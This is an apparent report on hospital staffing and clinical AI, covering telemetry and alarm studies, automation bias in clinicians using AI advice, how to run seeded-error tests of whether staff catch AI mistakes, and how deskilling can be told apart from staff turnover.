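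Nurses with one patient responded to alarms in 3.5 minutes, while those with more than two took 10.6 minutes. Some of that gap may exist because hospitals assign the sickest children their own nurse. But a hospital that sends alarms directly to nurses and also gives each nurse more patients should expect slower responses.

Hospitals can speed up responses to alarms and reduce their number without employing anyone to filter them. AONL's *Alarm customization improves nurse response times* reports that nurses responded 15% to 59% faster when researchers at Ohio State University gave urgent alarms a distinctive tone and a spoken message. Doctors can also order less monitoring. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients with chest pain that recorded 4.7 alarms an hour, while the monitoring changed the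 treatment of 0.2% of patients. When ten hospitals built national guidelines into their ordering system, they used significantly less telemetry with no significant change in outcomes (*Aligning cardiac monitoring with American Heart Association Guidelines*). A hospital that has done this first has a better argument for employing fewer technicians.

### Moving the technicians to a central unit

Cantillon and colleagues (2016) published the best-known study of remote telemetry. Starting in March 2014, Cleveland Clinic sent heart rhythms and other vital signs from four hospitals to technicians at a separate site. Over 13 months, the site monitored 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, about 17 a day to each. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* gives the results.

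Emergency teams went to 3,243 patients, and 979 of those had a change in heart rate or rhythm during the hour before. The technicians noticed the change and told the ward in 772 of these cases, or 79%. This is close to a true catch rate, because the researchers started from the emergencies and looked back for warnings. The other 207 cases had no accurate warning.

The hospital's most striking figure deserves less weight. In 105 cases the technicians alerted an emergency team directly. Of those patients, 27 went into cardiac arrest, and staff restarted the hearts of 25, or 93%. The hospital compares this with a national survival rate of about 24%. The two percentages measure different things, because many patients whose hearts restart die before they can go home. The hospital's figure also covers only patients whose arrest someone had anticipated.

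There were 126 cardiac arrests in the 13 months before the unit opened and 122 in the 13 months after. The hospital had tightened its rules for ordering telemetry at the same time, and the number of low-risk patients on monitors fell by 15.5%. The study is therefore good evidence that monitoring fewer patients did not lead to more arrests, but weak evidence that the central unit prevented any. It also doesn't support removing technicians, because they staffed the unit.

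The clinic's next step is more relevant to a staffing cut. During the study, each technician watched up to 48 patients, according to Lincoln Daily News. In a later Cleveland Clinic interview, *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring*, Cantillon describes about a dozen technicians covering 1,100 to 1,200 patients, or nearly 100 each. An algorithm combines the reason for monitoring, changes in the patient's vital signs and the ordinary alarms into one score. When the score passes a threshold, the patient's tile turns red, and a technician opens the record and decides whether to call.

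Cantillon says the unit still gives advance warning of about 80% of emergencies. If so, the software let each technician watch about twice as many patients with no obvious loss. In a randomised trial that Sandau and Funk cite, though, people spotted serious rhythms significantly later when they watched more than 40 patients. Cantillon's figure is the strongest evidence in telemetry for employing fewer watchers, but he directs the unit and gave the figure in a remark to a colleague, without the counts behind it. He also calls the service "secondary monitoring", which implies that somebody on the ward still has the first responsibility.

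Central technicians don't spare nurses all interruptions. In late 2023, one Cleveland Clinic ward still got about 820 notifications a month, around 27 a day, after a project had reduced them by 21% (Cleveland Clinic's *Raising the Alarm on Rising CMU Notifications*).

### Taking the watcher away

Only one of these studies, from 1997, directly compared a ward with and without a dedicated watcher. Funk and colleagues followed a 26-bed heart unit in a university hospital for nine months with a watcher and nine months without one, when each nurse was responsible for monitoring her own patients' heart rhythms. Hoffman summarises the findings in *Are Dedicated Monitor Watchers Necessary?*.

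| | With a watcher | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,185 | 1,198 |
| Sustained ventricular tachycardia (a dangerous fast rhythm) | 73 | 99 |
| Slow rhythms that needed treatment | 101 | 60 |

Deaths, transfers to intensive care and three other rhythm problems did not differ significantly. A manager could fairly cite this as evidence that a ward can cope without a watcher. But only ten patients died in the 18 months, too few for the study to detect even a large difference in deaths.

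Hoffman suggests that dangerous fast rhythms were rarer because the watcher noticed smaller warning signs and staff treated them before any alarm went off. The rise in slow rhythms is harder to explain. The researchers counted a slow rhythm only when staff treated it, so perhaps the watcher drew attention to cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Treating those cases could have been good care or unnecessary. The watchers were also registered nurses, and monitors have improved since, so neither result applies directly to technicians today.

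More recent tests of sending alarms straight to nurses mostly examine whether the message arrives. Hoffmann, Michaelsen and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel ECG Ward Telemetry System with Smartphone Based Alarm Escalation*, tried a system at a German hospital, partly because someone otherwise had to be at the central screen permanently. For 128 days, it passed major rhythm alarms from 26 monitors to three smartphones. Philips, which sells the system, says the system forwarded all of those alarms and could save 21% of the time staff spent walking. Delivery to the phones doesn't show how many alarms a nurse will act on when nobody has filtered them. In a survey of 56 neonatal nurses whose handsets received critical alarms, only 23% said they went straight to the room (*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*). The others first looked at the handset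 and considered what they knew about the baby, which may well be sensible.

Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, tested the whole response chain by simulating lethal heart rhythms on six units in three hospitals. Staff responded faster when the central station was on the unit, and more slowly when nurses felt busier. Staff experience made no difference. Surprisingly, staff responded faster when the watcher's message went through an intermediary than when the watcher contacted the nurse directly.

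The extra link didn't slow the response, probably because the intermediary was easier to reach than a busy nurse and could find whoever was free. Segall and colleagues warn that they could not fully separate these factors from other differences between the hospitals. Still, Mercy Health justifies its change in Springfield by saying that live data will go directly to bedside staff, and the results of this study, the nearest thing to a test of that idea, count against it.

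Shared responsibility has its own risks. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a nurse who silenced the alarm in a patient's room and relied on the telemetry technician, who had other duties while watching the screens. Removing the technician would end that misunderstanding, but it would leave the alarm to a nurse who had already silenced it because it was distracting.

### Alerts that a patient is getting worse

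Unlike a heart monitor, which reacts to what is happening now, a deterioration alert is a prediction. Software uses the patient's record to estimate the risk of a crisis in the coming hours and warns someone when the risk is high.

Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied the best-known system, Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, at 19 of the organisation's hospitals in northern California. Its alerts go to experienced nurses in a remote centre rather than to ward nurses. The remote nurses read the chart and, if they agree that something is wrong, phone a rapid response nurse at the hospital. The hospitals started at different times, so the researchers could compare patients who triggered an alert with similar patients who would have triggered one before the system was running. The risk of dying within 30 days was about 16% lower once the system was running.

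The good result came from software and nurses together. Kaiser put extra nurses between the algorithm and the ward, and gave the hospitals a set routine for responding. In terms of the table above, the software did the detecting, while people kept the filtering, interpreting and acting. Escobar and colleagues did not test the algorithm without the extra nurses and routine, so their result does not show how well a similar algorithm would work in a hospital that sends its alerts to the existing ward staff.

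Some bedside staff find alerts a burden even when a remote team screens them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, estimates in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires staff to assess every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser says it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its systems.

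Cantillon, who directs the programme in Cleveland, reports that a third to a half of the patients whose tiles turn red need something done, and calls that accuracy "quite high". A nurse in Modesto complains about roughly the same figure, and both reactions are reasonable. Half is far better than the rate for bedside alarms, of which fewer than one in a hundred matter. But in Cleveland a technician opens the chart to see whether an alert is real, while in Modesto the nurse has to leave a patient to find out.

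### When the signal is the nurse's own worry

The CONCERN system bases its warnings on nurses' behavior. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check vital signs more often than the schedule requires, look in at odd hours and add comments to the chart. CONCERN detects these patterns, which can appear well before the readings become abnormal, and shows the care team a risk level.

In 2025 Rossetti and colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or continue usual care. In units where staff saw the scores, patients' risk of death was about 36% lower and their stays were about 11% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, perhaps because staff acted on problems sooner. The fall in deaths is surprisingly large for a system that shows staff a coloured marker in the chart, so it would be good to see another trial reproduce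 it.

A hospital that used this result to justify having fewer nurses would remove the system's source of information. Suppose 20 of 500 patients on a ward are getting worse. Nurses take extra readings from 14 of them because they are worried, and from 48 other patients who turn out to be fine. An alert based on extra readings goes off 62 times and finds 14 of the 20. If the hospital then cuts staff and nurses have time for only half of those readings, the alert goes off 31 times and finds seven of the 20.

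On a dashboard, this would look harmless or even welcome, because there are half as many alerts and 23% of them are still correct. Someone looking only at the alert data couldn't tell a ward with fewer worrying patients from one whose nurses have no time to record their worries. Retraining the model on the new charting habits can't recover concerns that nobody wrote down. The loss is also unlikely to be spread evenly across patients. On the English wards where staff missed 16% of vital-signs checks overall, they missed 44% of those due for the patients with the most worrying scores.

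Automation can erase signs of nurses' concern from patient records, even without job cuts. If a wireless sensor records everyone's pulse every few minutes, an extra reading no longer means that a nurse was worried. An unusual comment may also mean less if software drafts the notes. A hospital that wants to automate this recording and also use a tool that relies on signs of nurses' concern has to check that the tool will still work.

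Nurses can also use continuous data without alarms. In *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms*, nurses on a surgical ward reviewed each patient's trends during their shift. They said that alarms would add nothing if everyone did this properly, and that they would want alarms only if false ones were rare. With this approach, someone who knows the patient still interprets the data, but each nurse needs time to look at it.

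### Virtual nurses and the number of patients at the bedside

The term "virtual nursing" covers two different arrangements, which makes the programmes harder to judge, even though they rely on nurses rather than software alone. In one, a nurse on a screen takes over admission questions and discharge teaching while the bedside nurse keeps the same number of patients. In the other, the hospital counts the virtual nurse as part of the team and gives each bedside nurse more patients.

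Suppose a bedside nurse has five patients in a 12-hour shift, which gives her 144 minutes for each. If a virtual nurse does 45 minutes of her paperwork, each patient gets 153 minutes of nursing time, counting the virtual nurse's. If the bedside nurse is then given a sixth patient, each gets about 128. The virtual nurse would have to do 144 minutes of her work for all six to get the original 144 minutes each, and even then some of the nursing would come from someone who can't touch the patient or smell an infected wound.

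An evaluation in which discharges got quicker and patients were happier while bedside assignments stayed the same is therefore evidence about adding virtual nurses to existing staff, and it can't justify giving a bedside nurse a sixth patient. Bedside nurses also may not gain much time. In a study published in late 2024, Muir and colleagues surveyed US hospital nurses who worked alongside virtual nurses. More than half said the arrangement had not reduced their workload, and some said it had increased it. About half thought care had improved, mostly by a little. These are opinions, not measurements of care, but bedside nurses are well placed to know whether they have less to do. Anyone reading a newer evaluation should first look for the number of patients per bedside nurse before and after the change, because without it the evaluation can't be used for a staffing decision.

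### What home monitoring shows about the human response

Trials of monitoring people with heart failure at home have produced conflicting results, and a common explanation is that monitoring works when skilled people respond to it. In Tele-HF, a US trial of 1,653 patients (Chaudhry and colleagues, 2010), the monitored group phoned an automated system every day to report their symptoms and weight, and their clinics reviewed the answers on weekdays. About half of them died or went back into hospital within six months, which was not significantly different from the group with usual care. In the German trial TIM-HF2 (Koehler and colleagues, 2018), doctors and nurses at a telemedicine centre followed about 770 patients day and night. Eight of every 100 died per year, compared with 11 of every 100 with usual care.

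Two other trials also had staff available to respond, and their results suggest that the doctors and nurses don't account for the whole difference. The same German group had already run a similar centre with round-the-clock doctors, in a trial published in 2011, and found no significant effect on deaths. In the American trial BEAT-HF (Ong and colleagues, 2016), nurses coached patients by phone and followed up worrying readings, but readmissions didn't fall.

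The patients also differed. For TIM-HF2, the researchers chose people who had been in hospital with heart failure within the past year and did not have major depression, because the earlier trial had suggested that such patients might benefit. Nearly all of them sent in their readings regularly. In Tele-HF, one patient in seven never used the system, so clinicians had no readings from them to respond to. The trials suggest that monitoring needs not only a capable response but also the right patients, usable information from them, and an effective way to act on it.

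A high response rate doesn't prove benefit either. In *Impact of Emergent Physician Notifications from Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry*, a trial of heart-rhythm monitoring at home with a Philips device, 85% of urgent notifications led to unscheduled contact with a clinician. The researchers had set a high threshold, reporting a pause in the heartbeat only after ten seconds, so that most notifications would need action. A lower threshold would find more patients but give staff more notifications to sort through. Every threshold involves this trade-off, and a hospital with fewer people to sort notifications has to choose a higher one.

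### Nurses' accounts and hospitals' claims

Much of the public argument about monitoring relies on nurses' accounts and hospitals' replies. Wells and Park, who wrote AI Now Institute's November 2026 report on nursing, built their inventory of AI tools from focus groups with nurses, industry sources and news reports. They examined three tools closely, including the patient-monitoring device Oxevision. Their method is good at finding problems that a vendor's trial would never look for, such as a nurse being unable to override a scheduling system. It can't show how common those problems are or whether they harmed patients. The institute also describes its health-care research as "action-oriented" (AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*), so readers should expect it, like a vendor trying to make a sale, to select cases that support its campaign.

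In a survey reported by the Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses at facilities that automatically predict patients' outcomes said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgement. But National Nurses United, which campaigns on the issue, ran the survey, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The hospitals' evidence is no stronger. Cleveland Clinic's articles are publicity, although the figures from its 2016 study were published in a medical journal. Kaiser's reply to Elven Mitchell describes its testing but doesn't give a false-alarm rate, the one figure needed to answer him.

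The dispute over BioButton at UC Davis Health, in California, is more informative because the two sides ended up agreeing. BioButton is a chest-worn sensor that tracked patients' heart rate, temperature and breathing. The hospital introduced it in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 and called it "transformational". Melissa Beebe, a nurse there for 17 years and a union representative, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and often led nowhere. In Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, she describes so many false alarms that it was hard to tell when one was accurate.

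Another of Beebe's objections was about what the sensor measures, so anyone could check it, and it holds whatever her union's position. Managers had told nurses that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain, to which these patients were prone. The early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and being hard to wake. BioButton measured none of these, and Beebe said that by the time pulse and breathing changed, the patient would be close to death.

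The hospital stopped using BioButton after about a year. Beebe says nurses were noticing the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device. UC Davis says only that the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. It could make that comparison because it had kept its monitors and nurses in place while trying the sensor.

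## Test whether the remaining staff notice when the AI is wrong

A hospital that has cut staff because of an AI tool can't do what UC Davis did with BioButton and check the tool against the full team. It relies on the remaining staff to notice the tool's errors, and it seldom knows how well they do. It is most likely to know clinicians' average accuracy when they use the tool. Because a decent tool is right most of the time, that average mostly describes cases with no AI error to catch.

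### Report right and wrong advice separately

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much an average can leave out. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from a simulation they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

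| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Average if the tool were right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 80.5% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes readers would behave as they did in the experiment. On average, the least and most experienced groups would be less than four points apart. But 50 of every 1,000 mammograms would come with a wrong suggestion, and the inexperienced readers would get about 40 of those wrong, compared with 27 for the very experienced. The third column is the catch rate to use in the missed-errors formula.

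These figures are probably too pessimistic for a real clinic, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. They also compare right advice with wrong advice, so to measure the harm from the wrong advice, we would need to know how the same radiologists rated those mammograms with no advice.

Even when researchers report harm from wrong AI advice, they may divide it by all readings instead of only those where the AI was wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer and lost accuracy in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so the rate that matters for oversight is 12 of 120, or 10%.

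The best-known figure for prescribing has the same problem. Khozam (2026), in *De-skilling, mis-skilling, never-skilling*, cites a study of general practitioners who worked through scenarios with decision software that was sometimes wrong. They switched from a correct answer to the software's incorrect one in 5.2% of their decisions. That is a share of all decisions, including those where the software was right. If the software was wrong in a third of the scenarios, the doctors gave up a correct answer in at least about 16% of the cases where they had started with one and the software was wrong.

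It also helps to count how often staff switch from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the AI's answer, and how often they do the reverse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples reversed their judgement to match an AI in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38. More than half of the reversals were therefore for the worse, which the paper's 7% rate of automation bias doesn't show on its own.

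### How much training protects people

Training usually helps staff notice when the AI is wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. In 30 readings of these scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 as normal without the AI's mark but only seven with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal with or without the mark. Each group had only three readers, but other studies found the same pattern. When AI feedback was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among student radiographers and by 4.3% among qualified ones (*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*). Khozam cites similar findings for heart traces, where wrong computer diagnoses misled less expert readers more.

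*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, suggests that experienced staff can resist bad advice without resisting all advice. On its index of automation bias, where a value above 1 means that the AI is misleading people, medical students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. The experienced doctors were also less likely than the students to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right.

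Fewer researchers have tested nurses. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) describes an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around wounds. Correct AI advice raised the odds of a right answer about tenfold, and incorrect advice lowered accuracy. Participants who had worked longer were less susceptible to the incorrect advice (odds ratio 1.89).

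Tajima also calculates that an AI must be at least 89% accurate to keep novice nurses' errors on complex tasks below 10%. A hospital shouldn't adopt this threshold as a standard, because the calculation relies on data from members of the public predicting the outcomes of speed dates, and Tajima presents the thresholds only as illustrations.

The most direct evidence on nurses comes from Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They gave 59 registered nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases each, with AI recommendations that were deliberately wrong in 11 cases. The participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), even though on average they trusted them less than the correct ones. They also rejected 112 of the 680 correct recommendations.

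It's hard to say whether nurses on a ward would do better or worse. The participants found out after every case whether the AI had been right, and they scored points for judging it correctly, so they had unusually good reasons to be suspicious. But they were assessing diagnoses, which is not most nurses' main job, and they had no patient to look at. Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections. If all 50 were for wrong recommendations, the nurses and physicians accepted 54% of the wrong recommendations they answered.

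How much staff say they trust an AI can differ from how they act on its advice, which is a reason not to rely on questionnaires. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 registered nurses in Timișoara, Romania, classed 27% as tending to trust AI alerts too much and 32% as resisting them, but nobody observed what these nurses did when an alert was wrong. The survey suggests that one hospital can have both problems, and that the nurses who resisted alerts felt least able to speak up in their teams.

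AI can mislead experts too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their training. Each physician answered questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites its sources, and could change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Of those 23 reversals, 17 came from the 48 decisions in which the physician started out right and CORA was wrong, so the physicians gave up a correct answer in about a third of those decisions.

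Physicians were more likely to give up a right answer when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong one. They kept their own answer in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 where no source seemed to support CORA. The numbers are small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Relying on citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where a source supported its answer and 66% of the others.

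Warnings and explanations are not enough to stop staff from following incorrect AI advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts over-rely on AI especially when the task is slightly outside their expertise. A senior surgical nurse covering a shift on a heart ward could be in that position.

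*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a small mammography pilot, found no significant difference in error between readers with more and less experience of mammograms. A small pilot can easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't outweigh the other studies. But together with the physicians who deferred to CORA, it is a reason to test senior staff instead of assuming they will catch the AI's errors.

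### What less-trained staff gain from AI

People with less training make more mistakes, so a good tool has more to correct. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* notes that non-specialists and resident doctors may benefit from AI but also be more prone to accept it uncritically. A hospital's total errors could therefore fall even if its staff catch few of the AI's errors.

The largest test of this took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after three years of study and a one-year supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to officers, some with and some without AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checks the record as the officer fills it in, and the officer must read and acknowledge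 a red warning before continuing.

Physicians who rated the records found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This meant one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14, a large gain for such a cheap tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda, so it was important for someone else to repeat the work.

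In a later randomised trial at the same clinics in 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The officers with AI wrote better notes, and reviewers more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. So the tool improved the officers' recorded decisions, but the trial didn't show that patients recovered more often. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

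In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers used an earlier version of the tool. The physicians judged the AI's advice harmful in 115 visits. The officers adopted the advice fully in 25 of those visits and partly in 42, and did not act on it in 48, a catch rate of 42%. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

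Officers adopted 58% of the harmful advice, and they made 22% of their risky initial notes safer after seeing the AI's response. The researchers conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because an officer who changed nothing could count as having adopted harmful advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found many in which the AI had endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes. For a hospital, though, the outcome is just as bad, because both the officer and the AI let the error through.

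In the later trial, reviewers rated 42 of 1,000 outputs linked to red warnings as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases, at least 634 of which involved advice they considered safe. These officers seem to have gone wrong mostly by not fully following good advice, and a test made up only of AI errors would miss that problem.

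Clinical officers in Kenya often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda runs regular audits and peer review. These may reveal a pattern of errors, but they are unlikely to stop a wrong prescription before the patient goes home. In most visits, the officer was probably the last person who could catch a mistake by the AI.

Both Penda studies tested adding an AI tool to clinical officers' work, so they support doing that, particularly where doctors are scarce, but not replacing doctors with officers who use AI.

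*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing less-trained staff who use AI with doctors. For each of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, one of 21 community health workers wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient. In the part of the study that properly randomised the order of the plans, physicians rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones.

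The health workers did little to filter the model's advice. Of its suggestions, 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physicians' plan, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. The workers followed about 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones. The physicians' plans aren't a perfect standard, and the workers would normally have referred many of these patients. Still, if the workers had been good at spotting bad advice, those two percentages would have been much further apart.

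Their reports did not show this. They said the AI helped them give better care in 95% of visits. They reported an AI error in only 0.5%, perhaps because reporting one meant extra paperwork, but when they left the study, more than half agreed that the AI sometimes made errors. Academic physicians who read the notes of 59 selected patients also preferred the AI-assisted plans, while the physicians who had treated those patients saw no clear improvement. A hospital that evaluates AI-assisted staff by reading their notes or asking them could reach the wrong conclusion.

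*AI Consilium* cites two randomised trials, by Goh and colleagues (2025) and Everett and colleagues (2026), in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources but did not clearly outperform the AI working alone. These results lend some support to a more radical argument for replacement, that people add nothing to a good AI. Models have improved since, which strengthens the argument for tasks where all the relevant information is already written down. On a ward, somebody has to gather that information. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's account of a patient's symptoms in place of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's plan. Replacing skilled staff may therefore make the AI less accurate, as well as leaving fewer people who can tell when it is wrong.

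### How to run a seeded-error test

The share of AI errors that staff catch varies so much with the tool, the task and the staff that a hospital needs its own figure. Some jobs have no published figure to use instead. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. A hospital can get its own figure from a *seeded-error test*, in which it places known mistakes among the AI's outputs and measures how many the staff catch.

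1. Choose mistakes that the tool really makes, using its error records and the staff's near misses. In Kenya, for example, the AI read "FGC", an officer's shorthand for fair general condition, as female genital circumcision. Keep the tool's usual wording and citations, since physicians easily resisted CORA's errors when no source seemed to support them. A clinician who is not taking the test should confirm that each planted answer is wrong and that staff have the information to discover it.

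2. Include omissions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them. To test for omissions, a hospital could delete an allergy from a chart summary, or replay a recording of a dangerous heart rhythm with the alarm switched off. Someone who spots every false alarm may still miss a silent failure.

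3. Decide beforehand what counts as a catch. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* scored trainees' reading of a breast image separately from what they recommended doing about it. A hospital can likewise record whether someone noticed the error and whether they got it corrected, which would have shown Adam Hart's difficulty in Nevada. The size of the remaining mistake matters too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

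4. Blind the staff to the timing. Tell them that tests will happen during the next few months, and that managers won't use the results to discipline anyone, but not which outputs are planted. Save the feedback until the end, because people who learn the answer after each case are being trained as well as tested.

5. Use the workload staff would have after the cut, including nights and interruptions. Plant errors sparingly. Choudhury and colleagues made more than half of their recommendations wrong, and anyone who meets that many errors will probably look harder than a nurse who meets one in every 50 summaries.

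6. Count how often staff reject correct outputs. A nurse who rejects everything the AI produces will catch all its errors, but she also makes it useless.

7. Remove every planted error before it can reach a patient. The safest way is to use invented patients or copies of old records, mixed into the normal queue but cut off from real orders. If a hospital plants errors in live work, someone outside the test has to follow each one, with the authority to stop it, and correct it by a fixed time whether or not anyone has noticed. Errors should never go into anything that acts at once, such as an infusion pump.

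8. Give the present team the same test. If the smaller team catches 60%, that could be a fall from 90% or an improvement on 50%.

Somebody with no stake in the staffing decision should run the test. A manager who wants the cut could choose obvious errors, and a union representative who opposes it could choose ones that nobody would catch.

### How many errors to plant

The number depends on how precise the answer has to be. For the usual 95% range, the calculation is:

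**errors needed = 1.96² × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ margin²**

If the hospital expects staff to catch about 80% of errors and wants to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points either way with 95% confidence, it needs about 62 planted errors (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1²). At 20 a week, that takes just over three weeks. Halving the margin to five points requires four times as many, about 246. To compare two teams with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, the hospital needs to give each team about 80 errors.

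These figures assume that each error is an independent test, which isn't quite true when the same nurse sees several. A careful nurse will tend to catch all the errors she sees, so showing 62 errors to two nurses mostly measures how careful those two are. The usual correction multiplies the number of errors by 1 + (errors per person − 1) × the correlation between one person's results. With four errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3, so the hospital needs about 80 errors spread over 20 people. It needs about 80 for each kind of error whose catch rate it wants to know separately.

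If staff catch all *n* planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. Reporting this figure is more honest than reporting a miss rate of zero. With a miss rate of *p*, the chance of catching all *n* errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 62 catches out of 62, the staff could still be missing nearly 5% of errors. To show that they miss fewer than 1% of potentially fatal errors, the hospital would have to plant about 300 and see them catch every one.

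The rule works for any count of zero, including a vendor's claim that an audit found no unsafe outputs. Korom and colleagues describe an early audit in which Penda's own quality team examined 100 of the AI's responses and rated none as unsafe, though one lacked enough documentation to assess. By the rule of three, up to 3% could have been unsafe. The later review of 1,469 visits with the same version of the tool found harmful advice in 7.8%, though only 2.5% raised major concerns. Chance can't easily explain the larger figure, so the two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently, which the rule of three doesn't account for.

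## Check whether the needed skills will survive once the AI does the work

A seeded-error test shows how well a team catches errors now. Almost everyone who takes one today learned the work before the AI arrived, so a good score partly reflects training and practice that the hospital may no longer provide. An assessor judging whether the score will hold for three years has to ask what could lower it.

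### Separate lost skill from a change in who works there

Besides deskilling (losing a skill) and never-skilling (failing to acquire one), *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes *mis-skilling*, in which a trainee learns something wrong that passes for real learning. A team can also catch a smaller share of errors without anyone getting worse, when beginners replace experienced people who leave.

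Suppose ten people check AI-written chart summaries. Eight trained before the AI was introduced and catch 80% of errors, and two beginners catch 60%, so the team catches 76%. Three years later, only four of the original eight remain, and they catch 75%. The other six are recent recruits who catch 50%, so the team now catches 60%, down from 76%.

| Cause | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Six beginners on the team instead of two | 8 |
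| Experienced staff slipping from 80% to 75% | 2 |
| Beginners catching 50%, where earlier beginners caught 60% | 6 |

A manager who blamed deskilling and sent the experienced staff on a refresher course would recover at most two of the 16 points. To tell the causes apart, a hospital has to test the same people repeatedly without the AI, and compare beginners with earlier beginners at the same stage. It needs to test those earlier beginners before the AI arrives, because nobody can reconstruct their results later.

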